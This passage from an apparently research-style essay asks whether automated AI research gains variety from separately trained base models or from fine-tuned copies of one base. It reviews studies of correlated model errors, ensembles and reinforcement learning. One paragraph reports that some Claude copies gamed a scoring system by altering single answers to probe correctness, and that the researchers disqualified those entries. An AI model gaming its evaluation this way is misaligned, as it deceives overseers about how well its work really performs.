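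When Subramaniam and colleagues trained only generators from LLaMA-3, the score was 50.5 per cent, compared with 57.4 when they trained critics too. The lower score was slightly below what untrained copies reached by debating. Models trained for separate roles also kept improving for longer. Over five rounds of training, Phi-3's score rose from 58.8 to 66.0 per cent and Mistral's from 22.5 to 28.2, while a single model trained on the group's answers stopped improving after one round and then got worse, having settled on a narrow range of responses. The separately trained copies kept their responses varied, and they did better than a single model whose sampling the researchers made more random to try to add variety.

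This is good evidence that a laboratory can get useful variety from one base, but it is less clear how much. If most of the siblings make the same mistake, the vote adds that mistake to the training data for all of them. The experiment did not include a team drawn from several bases for comparison, and its models are small or old by the standards of 2026. Separate roles also cost more than a single fine-tune because the laboratory has to train and run several sets of weights.

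### Copies with different assignments

The cheapest way to vary a workforce is to keep the same weights and give each copy a different starting point. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, working partly through Anthropic's Fellows programme, published a test of this on a real research problem. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel, each in its own isolated workspace. The copies could post findings to a shared forum and exchange code.

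The problem was how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The copies had to find a training method that got as much as possible out of the teacher's unreliable labels, here mainly judgements about which of two chat responses is better. The score was the share of the performance gap that the method recovered:

score = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

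where each term is an accuracy on test questions. If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, and the student would reach 80 per cent with correct labels, a student that reaches 65 per cent scores 0.25. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best score was 0.23. The nine copies reached 0.97 in five days, or 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.

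The researchers gave each copy a different, deliberately vague direction to start from. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to think about giving some training examples more weight than others. The copies decided everything else, including which experiments to run.

A second team of nine copies got no such directions. Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering or self-training, where a model learns from its own answers. The undirected copies' ideas soon fell into a few families, while the directed copies' ideas stayed varied. The directed team also made faster progress and finished with a higher score. The undirected team still reached almost three times the human score, which would put it a little below 0.69.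 Since there was only one team of each kind, luck may account for some of the difference.

A few words in a prompt thus appear to have made a large difference, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to avoid paying for a second base model. But the researchers supplied those broad directions, and a fully automated laboratory would need another source for them. In earlier trials, the researchers had Claude generate a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the pool leaned heavily towards self-training and a few other directions. More rounds of sampling and debate reduced this problem but did not remove it. The specific ideas also committed the copies to plans that sounded sensible and then failed.

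The comparison with people somewhat favours the copies. The two human researchers tuned existing methods, while the copies could invent new ones and submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some copies abused the scoring, for instance by changing a single answer to see from the score whether it was correct. Anthropic states that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

The methods carried over only partly to tasks that the copies had not worked on while developing them. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, but the gain of half a point was too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic describes this as the most effective method, but the full study lists it as one of the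 top ideas, with a score of 0.78 on the original task, so the trial seems not to have tested the method that scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspected that the signal they had extracted from the production model was too weak. They also observed that the copies' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models they were developed on.

A follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, found less benefit from different starting points. They used teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). They also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers for reducing seven of the ten. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, but the researchers could not revise their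 ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Chen and colleagues then gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from and compared them with 30 runs that chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. For jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests, the researchers also tested whether giving team members different ideas would help. Seven teams got no human idea, seven had all five members start from the same idea, and seven had each member start from a different one. The teams without human ideas did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error.

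The different ideas widened the search, but only briefly. The researchers measured variety with Shannon entropy, where H bits is equivalent to methods spread evenly over 2ᴴ families. Teams with five different ideas began at 1.9 bits (about 3.7 families), and teams with one shared idea began at 1.5 bits (about 2.8). The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of a run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, or about 1.3 families out of a possible eight.

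The search narrowed in other parts of the study too. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. Yet across the ten problems, teams that explored more broadly did not make more progress. Most improvement came early, but scores kept rising as the search narrowed.

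The two studies may disagree because they varied different things. The directions in April were vague, and each copy had to work out what to do with them. The ideas in August were complete proposals, which the agents could abandon after a fair try. All the August teams also read the same survey of published methods and followed a shared leaderboard, which gave them a reason to build on whatever was winning. The problems and the Claude model also differed between the studies, so none of these explanations is certain.

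In two further runs of the August study, Chen and colleagues let the agents test a method only if another Claude model rated it as sufficiently surprising. On a scale of 100, the novelty of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, well above the best human ideas. The winning methods also scored as well as or better than those from the ordinary runs. In a separate test that simulated conversations with users, the new methods did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. One base model can evidently produce ideas far from its first choices if a filter keeps rejecting those choices. But neither study gave the same problem to a team that included a second base model, so they can't show whether such a team would have found those ideas sooner, or found others that Claude never proposed.

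## How independent separately trained models are

A second base model helps a laboratory catch mistakes or find missed ideas only where it goes wrong differently from the first. Separate training doesn't ensure this. The programmers in the 1986 experiment made the same geometrical mistakes without talking to each other, and AI developers train their models on much of the same public text with similar methods. Researchers have measured how often models from different companies make the same errors, mostly on exam questions and forecasts, because those answers can be checked. Neither task is much like planning an experiment, so the results are only a rough guide to AI research.

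### Agreement on wrong answers

Measuring two models' independence by how often they give the same answer would be misleading, because two models that are each right 95 per cent of the time must agree on at least 90 per cent of questions, even if they share no flaws. Researchers therefore often look only at the questions both models got wrong, and count how often they chose the same wrong option. On a question with four options, three are wrong, so models that picked wrong options at random would agree a third of the time.

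*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a question wrong give the same wrong answer. It covered over 350 models, using answers stored by two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm, where 71 models had answered 14,042 questions, pairs agreed on average 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33 per cent by chance. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Agreement was above the chance rate for every pair on Hugging Face and for 97.5 per cent of pairs on Helm.

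Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair raises agreement when the other features stay the same.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On HELM, more accurate models make more similar mistakes, and accuracy has about six times as much effect on this similarity as a shared developer. This is a problem for a multi-base workforce, because a laboratory would only give research work to strong models. Goel and colleagues, using a different measure, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models grow more capable.

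Some pairs of models agreed on almost all their joint errors. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B agreed on 97 per cent, which is unsurprising because the vision model builds on the related language-only model. But Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, agreed on 99.87 per cent, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A laboratory that adds an outside model as its second base may not be able to tell from the model's name and developer how independent it is of the first.

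Agreement on errors does not measure how often two models fail on the same question. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. Those that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

### Faulty keys and tempting answers

A wrong answer key can inflate agreement by making correct models seem to share an error. If the key gives B when the right answer is C, every model that chooses C is marked wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports wrong keys and questions that lack necessary context in the exam behind the Helm data. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined extreme cases in MMLU-Pro, a version of the exam with up to ten options per question. On seven questions, at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and on six of those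 the key was wrong or more than one option was right. Such cases were exceptional, though. All 37 models missed the same 160 questions, and the key was correct for most of them.

Errors in the answer key inflate agreement more for accurate models, because those models make fewer real errors. Suppose the key is wrong on 2 per cent of four-option questions, both models in a pair answer those correctly, and they otherwise agree on wrong answers only by chance. Two weak models that really miss the same 30 per cent of questions would agree on 37.5 per cent of the questions where both are marked wrong. For two strong models that really miss the same 4 per cent, the figure would be 56 per cent. Errors in the key could therefore account for some of the rise in agreement that Kim and colleagues found among accurate models.

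They found the same rise when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, but here they compared the models' ratings with human ratings, which are subjective. An odd human rating makes two models look wrong in the same direction, much as an error in an answer key does.

Models also agree more when a question has a tempting wrong answer, because each is likely to choose it. Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, which compared 38 models on ten sets of questions. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question's wrong answers attract models in general. They then measured how far the pair's shared errors exceeded the level this estimate predicted, on a scale where 0 is that level and 1 is the maximum. The averages ranged from about 0.09 for the pairs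 that wrote most differently to 0.17 for those that wrote most alike.

These low numbers are less reassuring than they look, because the correction removes much of the error that nearly every model shares, and a second base model would not catch that error. The correction is still right for finding which two models are most alike.

### Errors in forecasts

Forecasts need no answer key, because the event either happens or it doesn't. They also allow a measure closer to the ρ of the effective-number formula. If a model gives an event a probability p, its error is

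error = p − outcome

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80 per cent for something that never happens has an error of +0.8. Across many questions, one can then correlate the errors of two models.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.77. It was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, and about 0.75 for the other two pairs. All three models also overestimated how often the events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This shared bias is constant, so the correlation doesn't capture it.

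The events happened between 2019 and 2025, so some of the outcomes might have been in the models' training data. Spiro flagged 27 per cent of the questions as probably leaked because all three models answered them correctly with more than 95 per cent confidence. The mean correlation on the remaining 414 questions was 0.78, so these leaks don't explain the result.

The check would miss a leak that only one model had absorbed. Douven's *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) used a stricter test, comparing 15 models on 94 questions resolved after every model's training data ended. On these questions, the large commercial models' advantage over small local ones shrank from 35.8 to 8.9 per cent. Leaks can thus badly distort comparisons of accuracy, but a leak to only one model would usually make its errors look less like the others'.

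A bigger problem with the 0.77 figure is that chance outcomes can make forecasters' errors correlate. When a coin lands heads, everyone who forecast about 50 per cent is wrong in the same direction, although nobody made a mistake. Two people whose forecasts of coin tosses scatter independently around 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would have an error correlation of 0.86. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but those figures come from earlier research on different questions.

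The published scores allow a rough correction for luck. The Metaculus crowd's mean squared error was 0.084, about half the models' average of 0.175. If all of the crowd's error was luck, subtracting it from both the models' shared error and their total error lowers their correlation to roughly 0.5, which is still far from independence. The corrected correlation would be higher if the crowd also made avoidable mistakes, as it surely did, and lower if the crowd benefited from news that the models never saw.

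### Different family, same errors

A November 2026 experiment found that models from two different companies were more similar than models from the same company. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same 300 claims and evidence. Each model had to say whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient.

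They measured error consistency, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often their accuracies alone would make this happen:

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If two models are each right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 52 per cent of claims. If the observed share is 76 per cent, the error consistency is 0.5.

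Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B scored 0.78 with Google's Gemma 4 31B but only 0.52 with the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B. Qwen 27B and Gemma were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. The two Qwen models share a developer and a family name, but they cannot be fine-tunes of the same base because they differ in size.

Much of this similarity may come from a shared habit of answering "not enough information". The larger Qwen gave that answer on 151 claims and the smaller one on 93. One claim named two men who had gone to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the prison sentences but didn't name the men. The small Qwen accepted the claim, while the large Qwen and Gemma both answered "not enough information". The instructions asked for evidence of the whole claim, and Pavlíček and colleagues had developed them with the small model. Different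 instructions might have made the two larger models look less alike.

Size alone doesn't explain the result either. Nemotron, a 30-billion-parameter model from a third family, scored only about 0.5 with each of the two larger models. It was also by far the weakest judge, with 99 correct verdicts compared with 156 for the large Qwen and 157 for Gemma. This fits the pattern that a model that makes different errors is often a worse model.

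### A model that errs differently

A strong model sometimes makes different errors from other models. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five models. They used 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament and gave every model the same research notes.

Averaging forecasts helps to the extent that they differ, by an exact rule:

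squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

If one model forecasts 60 per cent and another 80 per cent, and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The average forecast, 70 per cent, has a squared error of 0.09. It is lower by 0.01, which is the squared distance of each forecast from the average. A model that always repeats the others' forecasts adds nothing to this distance, however good it is.

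Aitchison and colleagues tried all 101 ways of dividing the five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one model. The best team took two from a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. On a scale where a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the best team without Grok 4 scored 1.7 points lower. Leaving out only GPT-5 or only Gemini lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points, because either could replace the other. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but it was valuable because its forecasts were less like the rest.

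This is the best evidence here that a separately trained model can contribute something other leading models lack, but the gain is small and uncertain. The researchers picked the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it, and they give no confidence intervals. They trust the ranking of the contributions more than the exact sizes. They suggest that distinct pretraining may have set Grok 4 apart, but they did not test this. The fine-tuned model also stood out, so pretraining was not the only source of difference.

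A laboratory could look for such models before giving them any research to do. Tieman and Markou compared the texts that each pair of models wrote in answer to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured similarity by how much space a compression program saved by storing two texts together, since it saves more when the texts share patterns. After they removed the part of the saving due to how often each character occurs, the most different pairs had about half as much excess shared error as the most similar pairs. Differences in meaning were almost unrelated to shared error, so two models can express different opinions and still make the same mistakes. The correlation between textual difference and excess shared error is modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after allowing for meaning and accuracy. The researchers did not use the result to build a team.

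### Why separately trained models converge

Shared training data is the most obvious cause. If a false belief is widespread on the web, it will appear many times in most models' training data. Spiro found that the models' forecasts were too high or too low on much the same topics as human forecasts made before ChatGPT appeared, with a correlation of 0.87. This would fit with the models having learned the errors from people, but the correlation is based on only five topics and disappeared on later questions.

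Models can also be trained on each other's outputs. Some of the merging experiments described earlier used solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to train Qwen models. This training can pass on the teacher's mistakes along with its skills, even if the two models were pretrained separately.

Similar methods may matter as much as similar data. Nearly all leading models are transformers, the standard architecture for language models, and Spiro suggests that training on human feedback may also lead them to make similar judgements. Some of the similarity between models exists before training. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained models with random weights had more similar internal activity than trained ones, at 0.86 compared with 0.61 on a common similarity scale.

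There is also an argument that larger models will be more alike whatever their starting weights. Statisticians divide a model's expected squared error, apart from noise in the data, into two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Separately trained models can become more accurate while their errors become more correlated. Bias is how far the average prediction over many training runs is from the truth, and variance is how much single runs scatter around that average. Experiments with neural networks have found that variance rises with model size at first, peaks and then falls. The error that remains is mostly bias, which all the runs share. If bias² and variance are both 4, half of the error is common to every run. If a larger model reduces them to 2 and 0.5, the total error falls by more than two thirds, but 80 per cent of what is left is common.

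This argument applies to repeated runs of one recipe, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and doesn't imply that different recipes must have the same bias. The theory behind it also describes idealised networks, and the remaining variance might still affect behaviour.

The Platonic representation hypothesis, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) explains it, holds that better models represent data in increasingly similar ways, even if their architectures and training data differ, and that they may be approaching one accurate picture of the world. A representation is the set of numbers that a model computes from an input. Converging on an accurate picture would leave models with fewer errors of any kind, so it would not by itself create shared errors. The danger is that models instead converge on a picture that contains the same errors as their sources.

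Critics dispute how much models converge. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that similarity scores can rise with model size by chance, partly because larger models have more layers to pick the best match from. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), correcting for this largely removed the rise in overall similarity. Models still increasingly agreed on which items are closest to each other, but not on how close they are. In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues, in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction itself can remove the trend, so whether models converge overall is still an open question.

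Similar representations matter to a laboratory only if they lead to similar decisions, and they do not necessarily do so. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that the similarity is mainly in how models process their input, before they settle on an answer, and that it was strongest on hard problems where their reasoning failed.

Most of the measured correlations are between models from different companies. Two base models from one laboratory would probably have more in common, since the same staff would choose the data and methods. But the laboratory could make them differ on purpose, which competing companies have no particular reason to do. None of these comparisons includes base models that a developer trained to make different errors.

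### The effective number with several bases

The earlier formula for the effective number assumed the same correlation between every pair of researchers. A workforce with several base models needs two correlations. Let w be the error correlation between two researchers on the same base, and b the correlation between two on different bases. Suppose n equally accurate researchers are divided evenly among g bases.

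Each researcher then has n/g − 1 colleagues on the same base and n − n/g on other bases. Adding up the variances and covariances of their errors gives the variance of the average judgement:

σ² × [1 + (n/g − 1)w + (n − n/g)b] / n

For a workforce of thousands, the terms divided by n almost vanish, which leaves

σ² × [b + (w − b)/g]

Dividing σ² by this variance gives

effective number = 1 / (b + (w − b)/g)

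With one base this is 1/w. With more and more bases it approaches 1/b, which it can never exceed.

The first two rows of the table use an assumed w of 0.9. Pavlíček and colleagues found an error consistency of 0.83 between one judge and a majority vote of five readings by the same model, which offers some support for a high value. The b in the first row comes from Spiro, and the b of 0.4 in the second is an assumption about what more independent models might achieve. The third row uses measured values from *SynthAVE* (2026), in which 21 judges checked labels for online shopping. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. A family can include several bases, so the errors of copies of a single base would probably correlate more strongly than 0.53.

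| Correlations | One base | Two bases | Three bases | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.9 (assumed), b = 0.77 (Spiro) | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 1.30 |
| w = 0.9 (assumed), b = 0.4 (assumed) | 1.11 | 1.54 | 1.76 | 2.50 |
| w = 0.53, b = 0.34 (*SynthAVE*) | 1.89 | 2.30 | 2.48 | 2.94 |

Large panels of real models provide about as few independent votes as the formula suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven families provided only about two independent votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that a panel of 32 provided between 1.97 and 2.23, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.43 to 0.49.

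If b is 0.77, going from one base to three reduces the variance of the pooled judgement by only 10 per cent, and a slightly less accurate second or third base could cancel that gain. If b is 0.4, the reduction is 37 per cent, and it would take a much weaker base to cancel it. In both cases, adding the second base reduces the variance more than adding the third.

The result depends on w as well as b. If training researchers for different roles could lower w from 0.9 to 0.77, a single base would have an effective number of 1.30. Three bases at Spiro's correlation would have an effective number of 1.23 if w stayed at 0.9.

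## How far fine-tuning makes siblings differ

Fine-tuning can lower w, the error correlation between researchers that share a base, only if siblings trained differently also make different mistakes. Fine-tuning changes how a model writes and which tasks it does well. It is less clear whether it changes the mistakes the model still makes after training, and most of the careful experiments used small language models or image classifiers.

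### Siblings in weight space

The possible settings of a network's weights form a landscape, where the height at each point is the loss and good models lie in valleys. Pretraining takes a model down into one valley, and fine-tuning usually moves it only a short way along the valley floor.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tested this picture with image classifiers. They fine-tuned some networks from a base pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained others from random weights. The tasks used chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick sketches. To see whether two trained networks lay in the same valley, they tested blends of the two. If Θ₁ and Θ₂ are the two sets of weights, the blends are

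Θ(λ) = (1 − λ)Θ₁ + λΘ₂

for values of λ between 0 and 1. Blends of two fine-tunes worked about as well as the fine-tunes themselves, and some worked slightly better. Blends of two networks trained from scratch got clearly worse partway along the line, even if both networks had started from the same random weights. Two fine-tunes were also closer together. On clip art they were 178 units apart, compared with 822 for two networks trained from scratch, although on X-rays the gap was much smaller (200 and 255).

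This shared low-loss region lets developers merge siblings by arithmetic, but it doesn't prove that siblings make the same mistakes. Two models with equally low loss could be wrong about different images, so Neyshabur and colleagues compared the mistakes directly. They found fewer images that only one model got wrong when they compared two fine-tunes than when they compared a fine-tune with a network trained from scratch. The images that a fine-tune got wrong and a scratch-trained network got right were mostly ambiguous, and a second fine-tune got very similar images wrong. Fine-tunes seem to keep their base's way of interpreting unclear cases. That would matter for research, because reviewers spend much of their time on such cases.

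Early snapshots from pretraining lay outside the finished base's valley, and the model entered it only later. Two forks made before then might therefore end up in different valleys, while later forks would behave more like fine-tunes. Neyshabur and colleagues didn't test forks, and they warned that pretraining may carry over differently in text. The merging results for language models are also consistent with a shared valley, but merging works less well after long fine-tuning, which may mean that siblings eventually leave it.

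### Older experiments on diversity

Researchers can train dozens of image classifiers because each takes little compute. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared 82 of them by counting the images that exactly one model of a pair classified correctly. They paired one ordinary network with models that differed from it by increasing degrees, first in random starting weights, then in training settings, architecture, training objective and finally data. Most comparisons used models with 74 to 78 per cent accuracy, so that a gap in skill would not be mistaken for a difference in which images the models got wrong.

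The more the training differed, the less the errors overlapped. The two models in the most different pair had accuracies of 76.5 and 75.5 per cent, and together they reached 83.4 per cent. Models trained on different data also had different strengths, with CLIP, which learned from captioned images, doing better than the ordinary network on man-made objects but worse on nature. Even weaker models could help. A model with 82.9 per cent accuracy rose to 86.7 when the researchers added only models with 77.4 per cent or less. But even the most similar networks in this study had separate random starts. Siblings share a finished base, so their errors would presumably overlap more than those of any of these pairs.

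In *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020) compared variety from fine-tuning with variety from pretraining. For each of 19 tasks, with 1,000 training images per task, they built teams of up to 15 image classifiers and combined the members' predictions.

| What differed between the members | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a single fine-tuned model) | 70.6% |
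| Random seed in fine-tuning | 74.9% |
| Settings in fine-tuning | 75.6% |
| Random starting weights in pretraining | 76.5% |
| Starting weights and data in pretraining | 76.8% |
| Pretraining, plus image alterations in fine-tuning | 77.6% |

The team with different pretraining gained 6.2 points over a single model, 1.2 more than the team with different fine-tuning settings. On altered versions of ImageNet, where the test images differed from the training images, its lead over the other team was 2.2 points. Some of the 1.2-point lead may come from selection, because the researchers chose from more than 250 bases the ones that looked most suitable for each task. Bases that differed only in their random starting weights also provided most of that 1.2-point lead.

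Fine-tuning gave much less variety in an early test on text. In *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model*, Kobayashi, Kiyono and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early Google language model, with different random seeds. Combining five of the copies added only 0.86 points on a test of whether two sentences mean the same, and 0.69 on a test of how similar two sentences are. The weights moved too little from the base to produce varied models. They then removed a different 30 per cent of the weights from each copy before fine-tuning it, which raised the gains to as much as 1.52 and 0.94 points. On four other tasks this method failed because the cut-down models were individually too weak.

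Changing the pretraining data had a larger effect on errors. Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, used two versions of ELECTRA, a language model with 14 million parameters. One was the standard version, pretrained on Wikipedia and books. They pretrained the other only on the text of the task itself, then fine-tuned both on that task. Their results make it possible to estimate w and b, the error correlations within and between bases, from the same experiment. If two models each have an error rate of e, and exactly one of them is right on a share d of the questions, their error correlation is

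ρ = 1 − d / (2e(1 − e))

For three of the tasks, the table uses a slightly longer formula that covers unequal error rates. The figures for a shared base are averages over pairs from each of the two bases, except accuracy, which is from the better pair.

| Task | Only one right: same base / different bases | Error correlation: same base / different bases | Accuracy of the pair: same base / different bases |
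|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence imply another? | 6.7% / 14.8% | 0.79 / 0.54 | 82.4% / 82.3% |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 4.9% / 8.9% | 0.71 / 0.48 | 90.9% / 91.6% |
| What topic is a forum answer about? | 5.4% / 9.6% | 0.88 / 0.79 | 65.3% / 65.6% |

Different pretraining lowered the correlation on all three tasks, but barely improved the accuracy of the pair. Across eight tasks, Krishna and colleagues found no significant improvement from mixing in most cases. On the first task, mixing helped little partly because one base was weaker, with an accuracy of 78.4 per cent against 82.3 per cent for the other. By these figures, at least one member of the mixed pair was right on about 88 per cent of the questions, compared with about 85.5 per cent for two fine-tunes of the better base. Averaging the models' confidence could not identify which member was right. A laboratory could use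 that difference if it can settle disagreements by experiment, but might gain nothing from it if it only averages opinions.

The pairs with a shared base differed only in random seed, so they were about as alike as siblings can be. The two bases shared far less text than two models from one laboratory would. For both reasons, the gap between w and b is probably larger here than it would be in an AI research workforce.

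### Sibling language models and unrelated ones

More recently, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) gave siblings different training data and compared them with models from another base. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* reports their measurements of 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. To test anchoring, for instance, they asked a model in one prompt what share of a budget to allocate, and in another they first asked whether the share should be above 74 per cent. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, on a scale from −1 to 1.

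The researchers fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three random seeds for each combination. They treated each model's 32 scores as a point in 32-dimensional space and tested whether the models formed tighter groups when sorted by base or by instruction data. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is near 0 if models are no closer to their own group than to the other one, and 1 if the groups are perfectly separate. Sorting by base gave 0.104, sorting by instruction data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014.

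In one test, fine-tuning brought out a bias whose direction depended on the base model. The researchers measured how far the believability of a conclusion affects a model's judgement of a valid argument. Both bases scored close to zero, but after their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most OLMo models still scored negative and most T5 models still scored positive.

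Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. Pretraining did matter more than fine-tuning, but siblings still differed a lot. Models from different bases were on average only about 12 per cent further apart than models from the same base, and some biases went from almost nothing to strong when only the random seed changed. The silhouette score of 0.104 is also low in absolute terms. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned, but both sets of experiments used general instructions, so they can't show what happens when one sibling trains for months on debugging and another on data analysis.

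Fine-tunes of different bases can also become very similar. In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026), fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and LLaMA had nearly the same pattern of success across 54 types of grammatical error (rank correlation 0.947), and no combination of models significantly beat the fine-tuned GPT-4o alone. The correlation compares whole types of error, so it mostly reflects which types are hard, and the two models could still have failed on different sentences. But the results suggest that a second base may add very little on a narrow task with clear rules.

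Nobody appears to have published a study of frontier models that fine-tunes one base for different research fields, counts the errors the siblings share, and compares the result with a second base. The merging experiments trained suitable specialists but reported the loss of the merged models, not the errors the specialists shared. Kim and colleagues came closer when they found near-total agreement between two related Llama models, but what separated those models was training to process images, which does not show whether training for a different field would change a model's answers to written questions. The value of w for a specialised frontier workforce is therefore a guess.

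### Reinforcement learning and the base's range

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming, where they can grade the model's attempts with an answer key or a set of tests. If this training gives a model abilities that its base lacked, siblings trained on different problems could end up with very different abilities. If it only makes the base's better attempts more frequent, the siblings can do only what the base could already do.

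Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt contributes

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

to the average. Suppose that a base has a 10 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems, and that after training it has an 80 per cent chance on 60 of them and none on the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the trained model wins by 48 per cent to 10. With 50 attempts, the base solves almost all the problems and the trained model still solves only 60.

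Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with up to 32 billion parameters, to versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, the success rate with a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the rate with 256 attempts fell. On a competition mathematics exam, nearly all the problems that a trained model could solve were ones its base model could also solve.

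A model given hundreds of attempts at a numerical answer could guess it by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest word problems each model solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. The pattern also held in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible, and across six training algorithms. Sampling more randomly from the trained models did not close the gap.

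This implies that siblings in a single-base workforce can differ in which parts of the base's range they use. One may solve geometry problems reliably while another has almost stopped finding those solutions. Together they may cover more than either does alone, but they wouldn't cover anything the base could never reach. Copies of the base without fine-tuning might be worth keeping for problems the specialists can't solve, provided that a test can recognise a correct answer among hundreds of bad ones.

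On long tasks, however, a fine-tune can have a skill that is new for all practical purposes, even if the base could already perform every step. If a task needs ten correct steps in a row and the base gets each one right 10 per cent of the time, it succeeds once in 10 billion attempts, too rarely for any laboratory to find the whole solution by sampling. A fine-tune that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time succeeds in about 11 per cent of attempts.

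### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would take a model past its base. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ProRL* by training for longer, and report that the model found reasoning strategies the base did not find "even under extensive sampling". According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the gains that support this claim came on tasks where the base did poorly, which were puzzles in which letters form two-dimensional patterns.

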